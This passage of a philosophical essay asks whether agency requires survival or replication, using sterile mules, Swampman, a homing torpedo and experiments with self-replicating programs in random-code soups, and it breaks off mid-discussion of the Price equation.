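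He adds that definitions are useful or useless, not true or false. If so, no counterexample could refute his definition, but it also couldn't be used to show that a system which cannot reproduce is not an agent. At most, calling such a system an agent would be less useful. Anyone who wants to defend the claim that replication is part of agency has to treat the definition as something that could be wrong.

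### The mule

A mule, the offspring of a male donkey and a female horse, is almost always sterile. It walks to the trough when hungry, and if the gate is shut it takes another way round. It shies away from a snake and remembers where it saw one. If a bacterium is an agent because it is "going to get food", it is hard to see why a mule is not.

The mule is a standard example in the debate about life. NASA has used a working definition of life as a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Evolution requires reproduction, so mules would seem not to be alive. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, calls this the "mule's problem" and discusses several ways to solve it. Defenders of a replication requirement for agency could try the same solutions.

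Kauffman's definition requires only that an agent be able to reproduce, so a healthy wolf that never finds a mate can still count as an agent. A mule cannot, because it lacks that ability. Saying that the mule could reproduce if its chromosomes were different does not help, because almost anything could reproduce with enough changes.

Bernard Korzeniewski calls sterile animals defective living individuals and compares them to a television that works except for the picture. Chodasewicz objects that his definition of life then has exceptions. The comparison is even less convincing for agency, because the way a mule looks for food is not defective.

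Tibor Gánti, another theorist of life, separated the criteria that every living thing must meet at every moment, such as metabolism, from "potential" criteria, such as reproduction. An individual can fail to meet the potential criteria, but the living world as a whole would not last without them. Chodasewicz replies that no known evolutionary mechanism has the goal of preserving the living world. This seems unfair to Gánti, who could mean only that life would die out if nothing reproduced, as it surely would. But Gánti's distinction does not help someone who thinks agents must replicate, because if reproduction is necessary only for the living world to continue, an individual agent can do without it.

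*Mules are infertile and thus cannot produce offspring*, a help page by the school-textbook publisher Apologia, says that a mule meets the reproduction criterion because its cells reproduce as it grows and repairs itself. But a dividing skin cell produces another skin cell, not another mule. The whole mule walks to the trough, so if the mule is the agent, this reading of the definition requires the agent's parts to replicate rather than the agent itself.

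Even requiring an agent to have dividing cells is too strict. In the adult roundworm *C. elegans*, the only cells that divide are those that give rise to eggs and sperm. Researchers can destroy these cells in a young worm, which then grows into an adult that has no dividing cells but still crawls towards food.

Chodasewicz's own solution is that evolution happens to populations rather than individuals. Natural selection requires some individuals to leave fewer descendants than others, and many leave none. The mule shares its genes with horses and donkeys that can breed, so it belongs to a population that can evolve. He suggests defining a living individual as a self-sustaining object that belongs to a set of things capable of Darwinian evolution. Without the self-sustaining condition, the products of a population, such as a bird's nest or droppings, would also count as alive. *On the applicability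 of the Aristotelian principles to the definition of life* (2007) similarly argues that life as a phenomenon requires some individuals to reproduce, but that reproduction is not essential to the individual organism.

This is the best of the three solutions for a biologist who wants to define life. As a definition of agency, it oddly implies that an animal could stop being an agent because of something that happened to other animals, perhaps on another continent. If a disease killed every horse and donkey but spared the mules, the mules would no longer belong to any population that could evolve. By this definition they would stop being agents, even though they would still come to the trough at feeding time.

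The biochemist Pier Luigi Luisi raised a similar objection about life. If we found a single organism on another planet, he argued, we could not tell whether it was alive until we knew whether it belonged to an evolving population. Chodasewicz answers that we would be very unlikely to find only one, since even Arctic sea ice has yielded about 46,000 culturable bacteria per millilitre. That may address the practical problem of detecting life, but the constitutive claim is about what could be an agent, so it does not matter how likely we are to find a lone organism.

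A defender could avoid the problem of the last mules by appealing only to their ancestry. The mules descended from animals that reproduced, whatever has happened to the horses and donkeys since. But it is unclear why an animal's ancestry should affect whether it is an agent now.

### Goals from a history of selection

The best answer comes from a theory of biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. According to Kauffman, Darwin would have said that this is because pumping is the effect for which the heart was selected. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the sound made no difference. Philosophers call this a selected-effects theory, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed it in detail in the 1980s and 1990s.

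One can build an argument about agency on it:

1. A system has a goal only if it can fail to achieve it, so something must determine what counts as failure.
2. The way the system behaves now cannot determine this, because a system that has gone wrong behaves wrongly.
3. A history of selection can. A part of an organism is supposed to do whatever similar parts did in its ancestors that caused them to be passed on.
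4. Only things that come from a line of replicators have such a history.
5. So only things that come from a line of replicators have goals.

This theory explains failure well. Almost no sperm reach an egg, but their tails are still for reaching one, because sperm exist today thanks to the few that did. The theory also lets us say that Adler's galactose mutants are trying to get food and failing, since their receptors exist because similar ones led their ancestors to food.

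The selected-effects view also accommodates the mule, whose legs, eyes and appetite all have histories of selection in horses and donkeys. But its requirement is much weaker than Kauffman's. Kauffman's agent had to be able to reproduce, while the selected-effects view allows an agent to be sterile as long as its ancestors were not.

The theory has more trouble with things that are useful for the first time. Kauffman imagines a mutation that lets his heart detect the tremors before an earthquake. He feels something odd in his chest, runs into an open field and survives. If he has enough children and there are enough earthquakes, detecting tremors will become a function of hearts in his family. On a selected-effects theory, it isn't yet a function of his own heart, because hearts haven't been selected for detecting tremors.

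That seems acceptable for a heart, but people also form new goals, such as visiting every station on a railway line, that did not help their ancestors reproduce. Millikan answers that natural selection can produce a general ability to form desires, and that each new desire gets its purpose from that ability. This is plausible, though it means that the connection between an agent's goals and its ancestors' reproduction can be very indirect.

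### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, which Davidson called Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and writes philosophy articles.

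Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts, because Swampman had never been in contact with the people and things he seemed to be talking about. Davidson did not intend the example as an objection to selected-effects theories, but other philosophers used it against Millikan and Neander. Swampman has no ancestors, so no part of him was selected for anything. On their theory, his heart has no function when he first appears. By the argument above, he also has no goal when he gets up to fetch a glass of water, even if he finds the kitchen tap broken and goes to the bathroom instead.

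Defenders usually accept this and deny that it matters. Millikan compares her theory to the discovery that water is H2O. We can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid with a different composition, but that wouldn't show that chemists are wrong about water. Similarly, she is describing what purposes turn out to be in the real world, where nothing like Swampman exists. Neander asks us to imagine an animal that looks like a cow but came about by the same kind of accident. If species membership depends on descent, it isn't a cow. We may have to get used to the idea that functions depend on history too.

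These replies are better suited to a theory of what hearts are for than to a theory of what agents are. The composition of water explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does, but Swampman's lack of ancestors explains nothing about what he will do next. To predict that, we need to know that he wants water and thinks there is some in the bathroom, and we would make the same prediction about Davidson. If a defender accepts this and still refuses to call Swampman an agent, the disagreement looks verbal. To make it substantive, the defender has to show that premise 2 is right and that nothing in Swampman's present structure could make it true that he had failed to get his water. Swampman's disappointment at the dry tap, which sends him to the bathroom, is a reason to doubt this.

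A defender might say instead that Swampman will soon have a history of his own, because he will try things and his brain will keep the habits that work. But this gives up the requirement for replication. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued that a trait can acquire a function when selection only keeps some things and eliminates others. A growing brain, for example, forms more connections than it needs and loses many of them. If a connection remains because of what it does, doing that is its function, even though nothing has copied it. If Garson is right, goals could require selection without requiring replication.

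An agent need not replicate even if something in its brain does. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, by Mani Hamidi and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, describes Darwinian neurodynamics, a theory in which patterns of brain activity spread to neighbouring networks according to how well they solve a problem. Brains may work this way, but the patterns that replicate would only be parts of the agent, just as the cells that replicated were only parts of the mule.

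### Replicators before evolution

Hamidi and Deacon also build replication into their minimal agent, but for a different reason, since they deny that evolution explains agency.

Hamidi and Deacon arrive at this by asking where goals come from in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to get as much of a numerical reward as it can. An engineer sets the program's reward. An animal's rewards seem to come from its body, which has to keep variables such as temperature within limits set by evolution. They take the explanation further back than many biologists would, pointing out that natural selection already needs things that survive and replicate, so it can't explain where the first of them came from.

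Hamidi and Deacon begin their own explanation with thermodynamics. A candle flame keeps its shape for a while, but only by using up the wax it depends on. They suggest that two such self-defeating processes could keep each other going. Their example is a simple virus-like particle that needs no host. Some of its molecules catalyse one another's formation, and the same chemistry supplies the material for a container, which assembles itself around the catalysts and stops them from drifting apart. If the container breaks, the catalysts can build another. Deacon calls this autogenesis.

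On their account, the particle already acts on its own behalf, because it can succeed or fail at persisting. Replication is a special case of the same repair process. Heredity comes later still, when molecules such as DNA take over storing the pattern. Hamidi and Deacon prefer this account to theories in which a self-copying molecule appears first, partly because such a molecule would be useless without something to read it.

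This conflicts with selected-effects theories. The first autogenic particle would have had no ancestors and so no history of selection. A selected-effects theorist has to say it had no goals, while Hamidi and Deacon say it had the first ones. Both want to connect agency with replication, but their reasons are incompatible.

It also makes replication look less important to agency than their definition suggests. If the particle can succeed or fail as soon as it maintains itself, it is an agent in their sense before it has produced any others. They could reply that a particle which rebuilds itself after damage is already replicating, since it makes a new copy of the old pattern. But this uses "replication" much more loosely, for what we would ordinarily call survival, since there is one particle before the damage and one afterwards.

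Even if they are right that no agent could have arisen from lifeless matter unless something had first maintained and replicated itself, it would not follow that every agent must do the same. The first books had to be written by hand because there were no printing presses, but printed books are still books. Similarly, replicators might have been needed for agency to begin, and might since have given rise to agents that do not replicate, such as mules.

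Hamidi and Deacon would probably accept the mule as an agent, since its body maintains itself as well as any horse's. But they argue that a program that gets its reward from an engineer can hardly have agency of its own, because its goals come from the engineer. This objection doesn't depend on replication. It would apply equally to a program that copied itself every night, as long as an engineer had chosen its goals.

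## A homing torpedo: a goal-directed machine that ends at its goal

An engineer chooses the goal of a homing torpedo. The torpedo steers towards a ship, corrects its course when the ship turns, and explodes when it arrives. It cannot make another torpedo, and it does nothing to survive the explosion. If it is an agent, then agents need not pursue survival or be able to replicate.

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between an actual state and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a short philosophical paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth,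 Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They argued that some machines are "intrinsically purposeful", and gave a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as their example.

They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. For the torpedo, the final condition is contact with a ship. They did not think all machines were purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to move without purpose. A clock is useful, but its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random.

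### Steering by error

The torpedo reaches the ship by negative feedback, which means the size and direction of its current error control what it does next. Suppose it is pointing 16 degrees to the left of the ship, and each correction halves the error. Four corrections reduce the error to 8, 4, 2 and then 1 degree. If the ship then moves 12 degrees further to the right, the error jumps to 13 degrees. The next two corrections reduce it to 6.5 and then 3.25, so the torpedo doesn't need to predict the ship's movement.

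In general, if e(n) is the error before a correction, k is the fraction of it that the correction removes, and m(n) is the change caused by the ship's movement, then:

e(n+1) = (1 − k) × e(n) + m(n)

In the example, k is one half. If the ship is stationary, the error never quite reaches zero, but the ship is wide enough that the torpedo still hits it.

The feedback is "negative" because the correction works against the error, but if the correction is too strong, the error grows. With k at 2.5, an error of 16 degrees to the left becomes 24 degrees to the right, then 36 to the left, then 54 to the right, and the torpedo swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar problem in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth,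 and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movements. They wanted one analysis of behaviour for both machines and organisms, and this similarity was their most striking evidence that it might work.

During the run, keeping the error small is a maintenance goal, but it serves an achievement goal, which is to hit the ship. Once the torpedo hits the ship, it has nothing left to do.

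The torpedo's steering does not depend on whether the torpedo will survive, so self-destruction is not one of its goals. Suppose a navy replaces the warhead with a dummy of the same weight so that the crew can recover the torpedo and use it again. The torpedo now survives its hits, but it steers in exactly the same way.

### Tests that do not mention survival

Several tests for goals or agency look at what a system does, or would do, without asking whether it maintains or copies itself.

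One test is whether a system has persistence and plasticity. It comes from the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel and, more recently, the biologist Daniel McShea. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, define persistence as a tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity as a tendency to find that trajectory from different starting points. The torpedo has both. It turns back towards the ship if a current pushes it off course, and it can find the ship whether the crew launched it from the east or the west.

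In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda illustrates the same pattern with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, the cheetah would have too. We can say the same of the torpedo and the ship.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on whether it is useful to take the "intentional stance" towards something. This means treating it as having aims and information, and predicting that it will do whatever would serve those aims. How useful the stance is depends on who is predicting. A sailor who sees a torpedo coming can predict that it will turn when the ship turns, without knowing anything about its wiring, so the torpedo passes the test. But the stance saves an engineer who knows the value of k very little work, because the torpedo is simple enough that the equation already gives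 its next heading.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

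Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse goes the way it intends only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will try to go left in order to end up on the right. The mouse changes its behavior because its actions now have different effects, which is the sign of an agent that Kenton and colleagues look for.

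Suppose someone crosses the connections to the torpedo's rudder, so that a command to turn right makes it turn left. Each attempted correction now increases the error, from 16 degrees to 24 and then 36. A torpedo with a fixed steering rule keeps following it and veers away from the ship. An ordinary homing torpedo therefore fails the test, because it can adjust when the ship moves but not when the effects of its own actions change.

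Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about a thermostat, which they consider an agent only together with the process that created it. If the heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the change. The same reasoning applies to the torpedo and its engineers. The engineers keep themselves alive and are products of reproduction, so an agent that includes them is not a clear case of agency without survival or replication.

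But the missing ability is easy to add. A torpedo could begin its run by moving the rudder slightly, checking which way it turned, and reversing its steering rule if necessary. This torpedo would cope with crossed connections but would still blow up on reaching the ship. The extra circuit doesn't maintain the torpedo or help it reproduce.

Whether the improved torpedo adapts depends on how we model it. It adapts if we model its steering rule as something that can vary, but not if we model its whole program as one unchanging rule. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method's results depend on which variables the modeller includes, and that the level of detail may affect whether it finds an agent at all. A critic could object that "try the rudder, then choose the rule" is just a longer fixed rule, but the mouse could fail in the same way, because we could also treat the way its brain learns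 about ice as one unchanging rule.

Bacteria also have trouble passing the strict test. Adler's mutants kept swimming towards galactose after it was no longer useful to them, so this kind of swimming does not adapt to a change in what it achieves. Evolution would have produced different receptors if galactose had always been useless, so we could count a bacterium together with the evolution that shaped it as an agent. By the same reasoning, it seems only fair to count the torpedo together with its engineers. The simulated cells that steered by their metabolism do better on the test, because they abandoned a food as soon as they could no longer use it.

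### A ball in a bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom and stops, and if we nudge it, it rolls back. By the definitions above it has plasticity and persistence, and it also "ends at its goal". If these properties are our only reason for calling the torpedo an agent, we would have to call the marble and a great many other things agents too.

Babcock and McShea accept part of this. They hold that a rock falling down a well really is goal-directed, though only minimally, because the gravitational field directs it towards the bottom. But they don't think the rock has any significant agency, because they count as agents only goal-directed systems in which larger internal structures direct smaller ones. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but only the second swimmer's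 wants control the movement. Similarly, a bacterium controls its flagellum, while a rock controls no part of itself.

By this standard the torpedo seems to have some agency, since its guidance system directs its rudder. Babcock and McShea accept nonliving agents. They attribute a degree of agency to hurricanes, in which the large rotating mass of air directs the eye and the wall around it.

The torpedo also differs from the marble in its source of energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues first separate active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. The torpedo has a motor, while the marble uses the energy that someone gave it by lifting it. The torpedo also has a sensor that registers how far off course it is, and the marble has no equivalent. This sensor can be wrong. If it reads ten degrees too far to the left, the torpedo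 will steer to the wrong place. Saying that the marble wants to reach the bottom adds nothing, because we can already predict where it will go from gravity and the shape of the bowl.

So the objection is right that persistence and plasticity alone are too easy to satisfy to be a test of agency. But we can rule out the marble because it lacks a source of energy, control over its own parts and sensitivity to error, and none of these requires a system to preserve or copy itself.

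The torpedo depends on the ship's signal, but this need not mean that the signal controls it from outside, much as gravity controls the marble, because animals depend on outside guidance too. Dung beetles use polarised light from the sky to roll their dung away from rivals in a straight line. Babcock and McShea describe experiments in which researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, and the beetles could not find their way from the pile. Few people would take this to mean that the escape is not the beetle's own behaviour.

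Babcock and McShea think a beetle that cannot see the sky has *more* agency than one that can, because less of what it does is under outside control. They say the same of a bacterium with no food gradient to follow. They regard this as a virtue of their theory, since an organism can have too much of a trait, and a fully independent bacterium starves. If they are right, a torpedo circling in an empty sea has more agency than one closing in on a ship. But they are using "agency" to measure how independent a system is of outside control. In the broad working sense, which requires some competence at bringing a goal about, the torpedo closing in on the ship is the better example of agency.

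### A target that is not there

Under the 1943 definition, purposeful behaviour aims at a final relation to some other object or event. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that people can have purposes involving things that do not exist. An explorer can spend years looking for El Dorado, but there is no city of gold for him to reach, so it is unclear how his behaviour could be purposeful under that definition.

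Roderick Chisholm's *Intentional Inexistence* explains why this might separate minds from machines. We can hope for, desire or look for something whether or not it exists. The Greek philosopher Diogenes went looking for an honest man, and he could have done so even if there were none. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that only mental phenomena have objects in this way. If he was right, the torpedo, being merely physical, isn't really looking for anything.

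Taylor's objection does show that the 1943 definition needs repair, because a goal can't always be a relation to an actual object. But we can define a goal by what the system would do in various situations. Fulda's version is that if reaching the goal had required a different action, the system would have taken that action instead. The explorer goes up one river, but would have gone up another if he had thought El Dorado was there. A torpedo in an empty sea might circle until it detects a ship, and would have turned north if there had been one to the north. We can describe the torpedo's goal this way even if no ship exists.

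This does not tell us exactly what the torpedo's goal is. Suppose it homes on engine noise and hits a loudspeaker that someone has lowered into the water. We could say that it failed to hit a ship or that it succeeded in hitting a source of noise. Adler's mutants raise the same question, since they were either looking for food and failing or looking for galactose and succeeding. Animals and bacteria can have goals even when we can't say precisely what those goals are, so the same uncertainty shouldn't count against the torpedo. The uncertainty doesn't support the view that agents must pursue survival either, because on both descriptions the torpedo blows up when it succeeds.

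### Whose goal is it?

People who deny that the torpedo is an agent most often argue that it got its goal from someone else. Fulda calls the goals of guided missiles and thermostats "derivative" because a designer determined them, and reserves the word "agent" for systems whose goals are intrinsic. Hans Jonas made a similar criticism of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that Wiener founded. He thought that organisms have goals because they must keep rebuilding themselves, while a machine like the torpedo can serve a purpose without having one of its own.

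It helps to separate where the torpedo's goal came from, whether the torpedo has the goal now, and whether anything matters to the torpedo.

The torpedo's goal came from engineers, but a goal can come from someone else and still belong to the one who pursues it. A child may take up the violin only because her parents insist, and still be practising every evening at thirty because she wants to play well. Rosenblueth and colleagues remark that the ultimate model of a cat would be another cat, whether born or made in a laboratory. The laboratory cat's interest in mice would come from the chemists who made it, but it would stalk mice like any other cat.

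A defender of the objection can point out that the torpedo carries out somebody's plan, while ordinary cats and bacteria do not, because they got their goals from natural selection, which had no purposes of its own. This difference is why we blame people and not torpedoes for sinking ships. But it concerns who is responsible for the goal, and does not show that the torpedo lacks one.

The torpedo has a goal of its own, and does not merely serve its makers' goal, in the sense that it keeps pursuing the goal even if they change their minds. Suppose a navy launches a torpedo and learns a minute later that the enemy crew has surrendered the ship. Nobody wants to sink the ship any more, but the torpedo keeps turning towards it. We can no longer predict what the torpedo will do from its makers' wishes, but we can still predict it from the goal of hitting the ship. A clock also keeps ticking after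 its owner stops caring about the time, but its ticking isn't directed at a goal.

Jonas seems to be right that nothing matters to the torpedo. If it misses, runs out of fuel and sinks, it has failed, but nothing bad has happened to it. We have no reason to think it has feelings or interests, and unlike a living cell, it doesn't have to keep rebuilding itself. The enactive theorists discussed earlier would say that sugar means something to a bacterium in a way that a ship doesn't to a torpedo.

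This could be a good reason not to call the torpedo an agent, if "agent" means something for which things can go well or badly. The broad working sense of "agent" does not require that. A defender of the survival view who does require it still has to show that things can matter only to systems that maintain themselves. That is essentially the premise that only self-maintenance could give a system norms of its own, which the argument from bacteria did not support well enough.

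Fulda compares two kinds of theory of agency. Constitutive accounts, such as Moreno and Mossio's, define agency by a system's internal organisation. In their account, an agent's interactions with its surroundings help to maintain that organisation. Dynamical accounts, such as the philosopher Denis Walsh's, define agency by a pattern of behaviour in which an agent selects from a repertoire of possible responses according to how its surroundings help or hinder its goals.

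Fulda argues that constitutive accounts get organisms' goals wrong, because many of them are not necessary for continued existence. An animal can survive if it fails to catch a particular insect, or if its body fails to lower its temperature slightly. Constitutive accounts also make failure too drastic, since a system can function badly for a long time without ceasing to exist. A defender could reply that catching insects helps to keep the animal alive in general, even if no single insect does. This reply is plausible for insects but harder to extend to the smoker who walks through the rain for cigarettes.

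Dynamical accounts have the opposite problem. They treat the inside of the system as a black box, so they do not explain how agents are physically possible. Fulda therefore proposes combining the two, with viscosity as a model. Honey, water and milk are made of different molecules, but physicists can describe the viscosity of each by how it flows, then explain separately how its molecules produce that flow. In the same way, we would characterise agency by behaviour, and use self-maintaining organisation to explain how organisms achieve it.

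This proposal is attractive, but it makes the torpedo harder to exclude. If self-maintenance only explains how organisms come to behave as agents, other systems might come to do so by other means. Fulda excludes machines on the grounds that their goals are not intrinsic. But Fulda also says that a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they belong to the overall dynamics of the bacterium and its surroundings, not because they are physically inside it. The torpedo's goal belongs to the dynamics of the torpedo and the ship in much the same way.

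Fulda could answer that the bacterium needs glucose, while the torpedo doesn't need ships. But if that need is metabolic, this answer makes metabolism part of what agency is, when it was supposed to explain how organisms achieve agency.

### What the torpedo proves

If the torpedo is an agent, neither survival nor replication is necessary to agency, because the torpedo does not act to keep itself in existence and cannot replicate. In that case, agents that end when they reach their goal are also possible, since engineers have built them.

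The simplest homing torpedo does nothing to avoid breaking up on its way to the ship. It steers towards the ship even if there is a rock in between. This counts against a defender who might say that the torpedo pursues survival until it hits the ship, because it has to stay intact to do so. A more elaborate torpedo could steer round the rock, but this would be instrumental self-preservation, and it would end when the torpedo reached the ship.

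The torpedo does not show that agents that stop at their goal could arise without agents that survive and reproduce, because torpedoes depend on engineers, whose ancestors survived and reproduced. Nor does it show how common such agents would be without natural selection. The torpedo's task is also so short that we can't infer that an agent with a longer or more complicated goal could achieve it without maintaining itself. A torpedo that had to wait on the seabed for a year, for example, would need some way to look after its battery.

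If the torpedo is not an agent, the strength of the example depends on the reason for excluding it. Someone who excludes it because it could not cope with a reversed rudder should accept an improved torpedo that tests its rudder first. If the objection is that its goal came from engineers, the question remains open, because an agent whose goal did not come from a designer might also reach that goal and stop. Someone who thinks that agents must be able to benefit or suffer has a reason to exclude the torpedo, but still has to show that only self-maintaining systems can benefit or suffer. And if the only reason is that the torpedo does not preserve itself, the claim that survival is constitutive of agency becomes true by definition.

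Whichever of these is right, a system can pursue a moving target, correct its mistakes and reach the target from many starting points without maintaining or copying itself. So a bacterium's ability to do the same things on its way to sugar is not evidence that survival or replication is part of what makes it an agent.

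## A soup of random programs: why selection makes stopping agents rare

Engineers keep building torpedoes, which stop when they reach their goal, but agents like this are hard to find where nobody builds them. According to the selection argument, we should expect this even if such agents are possible, because things that last or copy themselves come to outnumber things that do neither. Computer experiments are a good way to watch this happen, because they can begin before anything copies itself.

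### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with short programs made of random bytes, usually 131,072 of them at 64 bytes each. They called this collection a soup, after the primordial soup in which life may have begun.

The programs were in BFF, a variant of a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program has two or three instructions on average, and its other bytes do nothing. The instructions can move two pointers along the memory, change a byte, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a series of steps. A running program reads and writes in the same memory that holds its code, so it can rewrite itself.

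The experiment repeats a simple procedure:

1. The computer picks two programs at random and joins them end to end.
2. It runs the result as one program of 128 bytes, with a limit on the number of steps.
3. It cuts the result in half and puts both halves back in the soup.

In most runs the computer also occasionally changes a byte at random. The experimenters set no fitness function, so they did not score or reward the programs. But if a program happens to copy its own bytes over its partner's, the soup contains two copies of it.

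In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The team detected these takeovers by compressing the contents of the soup, because thousands of copies of the same program compress very well, while random bytes hardly compress.

Replicators also arose when the team turned off the random changes, so that programs changed only by rewriting themselves and each other. The choice of language mattered more. The team never saw a replicator arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although replicators are possible in it.

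In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who include members of the original team, have since revised part of the explanation. They built a detector that checks whether a program still reproduces most of its bytes after five rounds of copying next to random partners. In the version of BFF they mainly used, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions, when they had tested 5 million programs. When they generated programs at random instead, they had to test 29 million to find one. At that rate, only about one soup in 220 would contain a replicator from the start, so the interactions do seem to help.

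However, interactions between programs may help produce replicators mainly by changing the mix of bytes. When Knierim and colleagues generated random programs using bytes in the proportions that interacting programs write, they found a replicator after 1.7 million programs on average. When they made about half the bytes instructions, they needed only 450,000. This speed depends on choosing a good mix, since small random changes using an ordinary mix of bytes found replicators much more slowly than the soup did. Still, the results suggest that interaction is not an unusually good way to find replicators.

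Replicators need interaction to spread, because a program cannot overwrite another that it never interacts with. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far programs could combine pieces of code they had copied earlier. Replicators still arose but did not take over. How often replicators arise is therefore a separate question from how well they spread, and the selection argument is mostly about how well they spread.

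Few of these programs are agents in the working sense, and neither is Spiegelman's RNA. A typical BFF replicator copies itself over whatever is next to it and doesn't adjust if the copy goes wrong. Selection doesn't depend on goals, so replicators that had goals would take over in the same way. Scharf (2019), in *The Urgency of Agency*, finds this hard to keep in mind, partly because it is so natural in English to say that organisms do things "in order to survive".

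### Programs that solve a task and stop

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random programs among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial for its programs to calculate. If a program gave the right answer for three test inputs, its chance of interacting with another program rose from 30% to as much as 100%. The program still had to copy itself during the interaction.

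This is a fairly direct test of the selection argument, because a program could solve its task perfectly and do nothing else. Programs that could copy themselves eventually overwrote those that only solved their task, however well they solved it. The first replicators to spread used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and the number of tasks the population could solve fell as they spread. It recovered when a replicator took over that needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for other code.

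Cicala and colleagues' soup was less free of outside influence than the original one, because they favoured programs that solved tasks. But if those programs lost to replicators even with this help, they would presumably have lost without it.

The team also penalised calculation by making a successful program less likely to interact the more steps it had used. Programs then evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they halted only during tests and went on to copy themselves when they met another program. They could distinguish the two situations because a particular memory register was always zero during interactions and usually not zero during tests. Selection therefore favoured stopping at the end of the task, as long as the program still copied itself when it had the chance.

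### How copying outruns everything else

A little algebra shows why the replicators win. Suppose that agents of some kind arise from scratch at a rate of s a day. Each one makes b copies of itself a day on average, and agents stop or break at a rate of d a day, so that an average agent lasts T = 1/d days. If there are N of them, then:

change in N per day = s + bN − dN

Stopping agents that make no copies have b = 0. Their number, N, stops changing when they arise as fast as they disappear, or s = dN. N therefore settles at s/d, which equals sT. If 100 arise every day and each lasts ten days, about 1,000 exist at any time.

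If the agents make some copies, but b is less than d, their number settles at s/(d − b). With s at 100 and d at 0.1, this gives:

| Copies per agent per day (b) | Number of agents in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 0.09 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | Grows by 100 a day without settling |
| More than 0.1 | Grows exponentially |

Below the threshold, copying only multiplies the number of agents that arise from scratch. Above it, each agent makes more than one copy of itself, on average, before it disappears, and the population grows in proportion to e^((b − d)t), where t is the time in days. It would keep growing even if no more agents arose from scratch.

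Suppose a single replicator appears among the 1,000 stopping agents, and its descendants double in number every day. On day 10 there are 1,024 of them, more than the stopping agents. On day 20 there are over a million, and fewer than one agent in a thousand is a stopping agent. Even if stopping agents arose a thousand times as often, so that a million existed at any time, the replicators would pass them only ten days later, on day 20.

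The doubling can't go on for long. If each replicator weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, together they would outweigh the Earth by day 133. Long before that, they would run short of space or materials, which would reduce b or increase d until they were equal. The population would then stop growing at roughly the largest size its surroundings could support.

The replicators can keep competing with one another after that. *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the simplest model of this, the replicator dynamics, for a population with two types that copy themselves exactly. If p is the share of type A, and W_A and W_B are the average numbers of offspring that each type leaves, then A's share in the next generation is:

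p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

If A starts as half of the population and leaves three offspring for every two of B's, its share rises to 60% after one generation and about 69% after two. A type that leaves no offspring has a share of zero after one generation, whatever else it accomplished. This model is stricter than the soup because it assumes that parents die when they reproduce and that nothing arises from scratch.

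### Does lasting without copying count as selection?

Under the formula sT, things can also become common by lasting for a very long time. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins called Darwin's "survival of the fittest" a special case of a more general "survival of the stable". *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) quotes the biologist Leigh Van Valen's example of sand. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, but its quartz hardly changes. Most beaches are therefore full of quartz, even though quartz grains don't reproduce.

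Whether this is natural selection depends partly on how we describe it. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, doesn't require reproduction. One version is:

change in average Z = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

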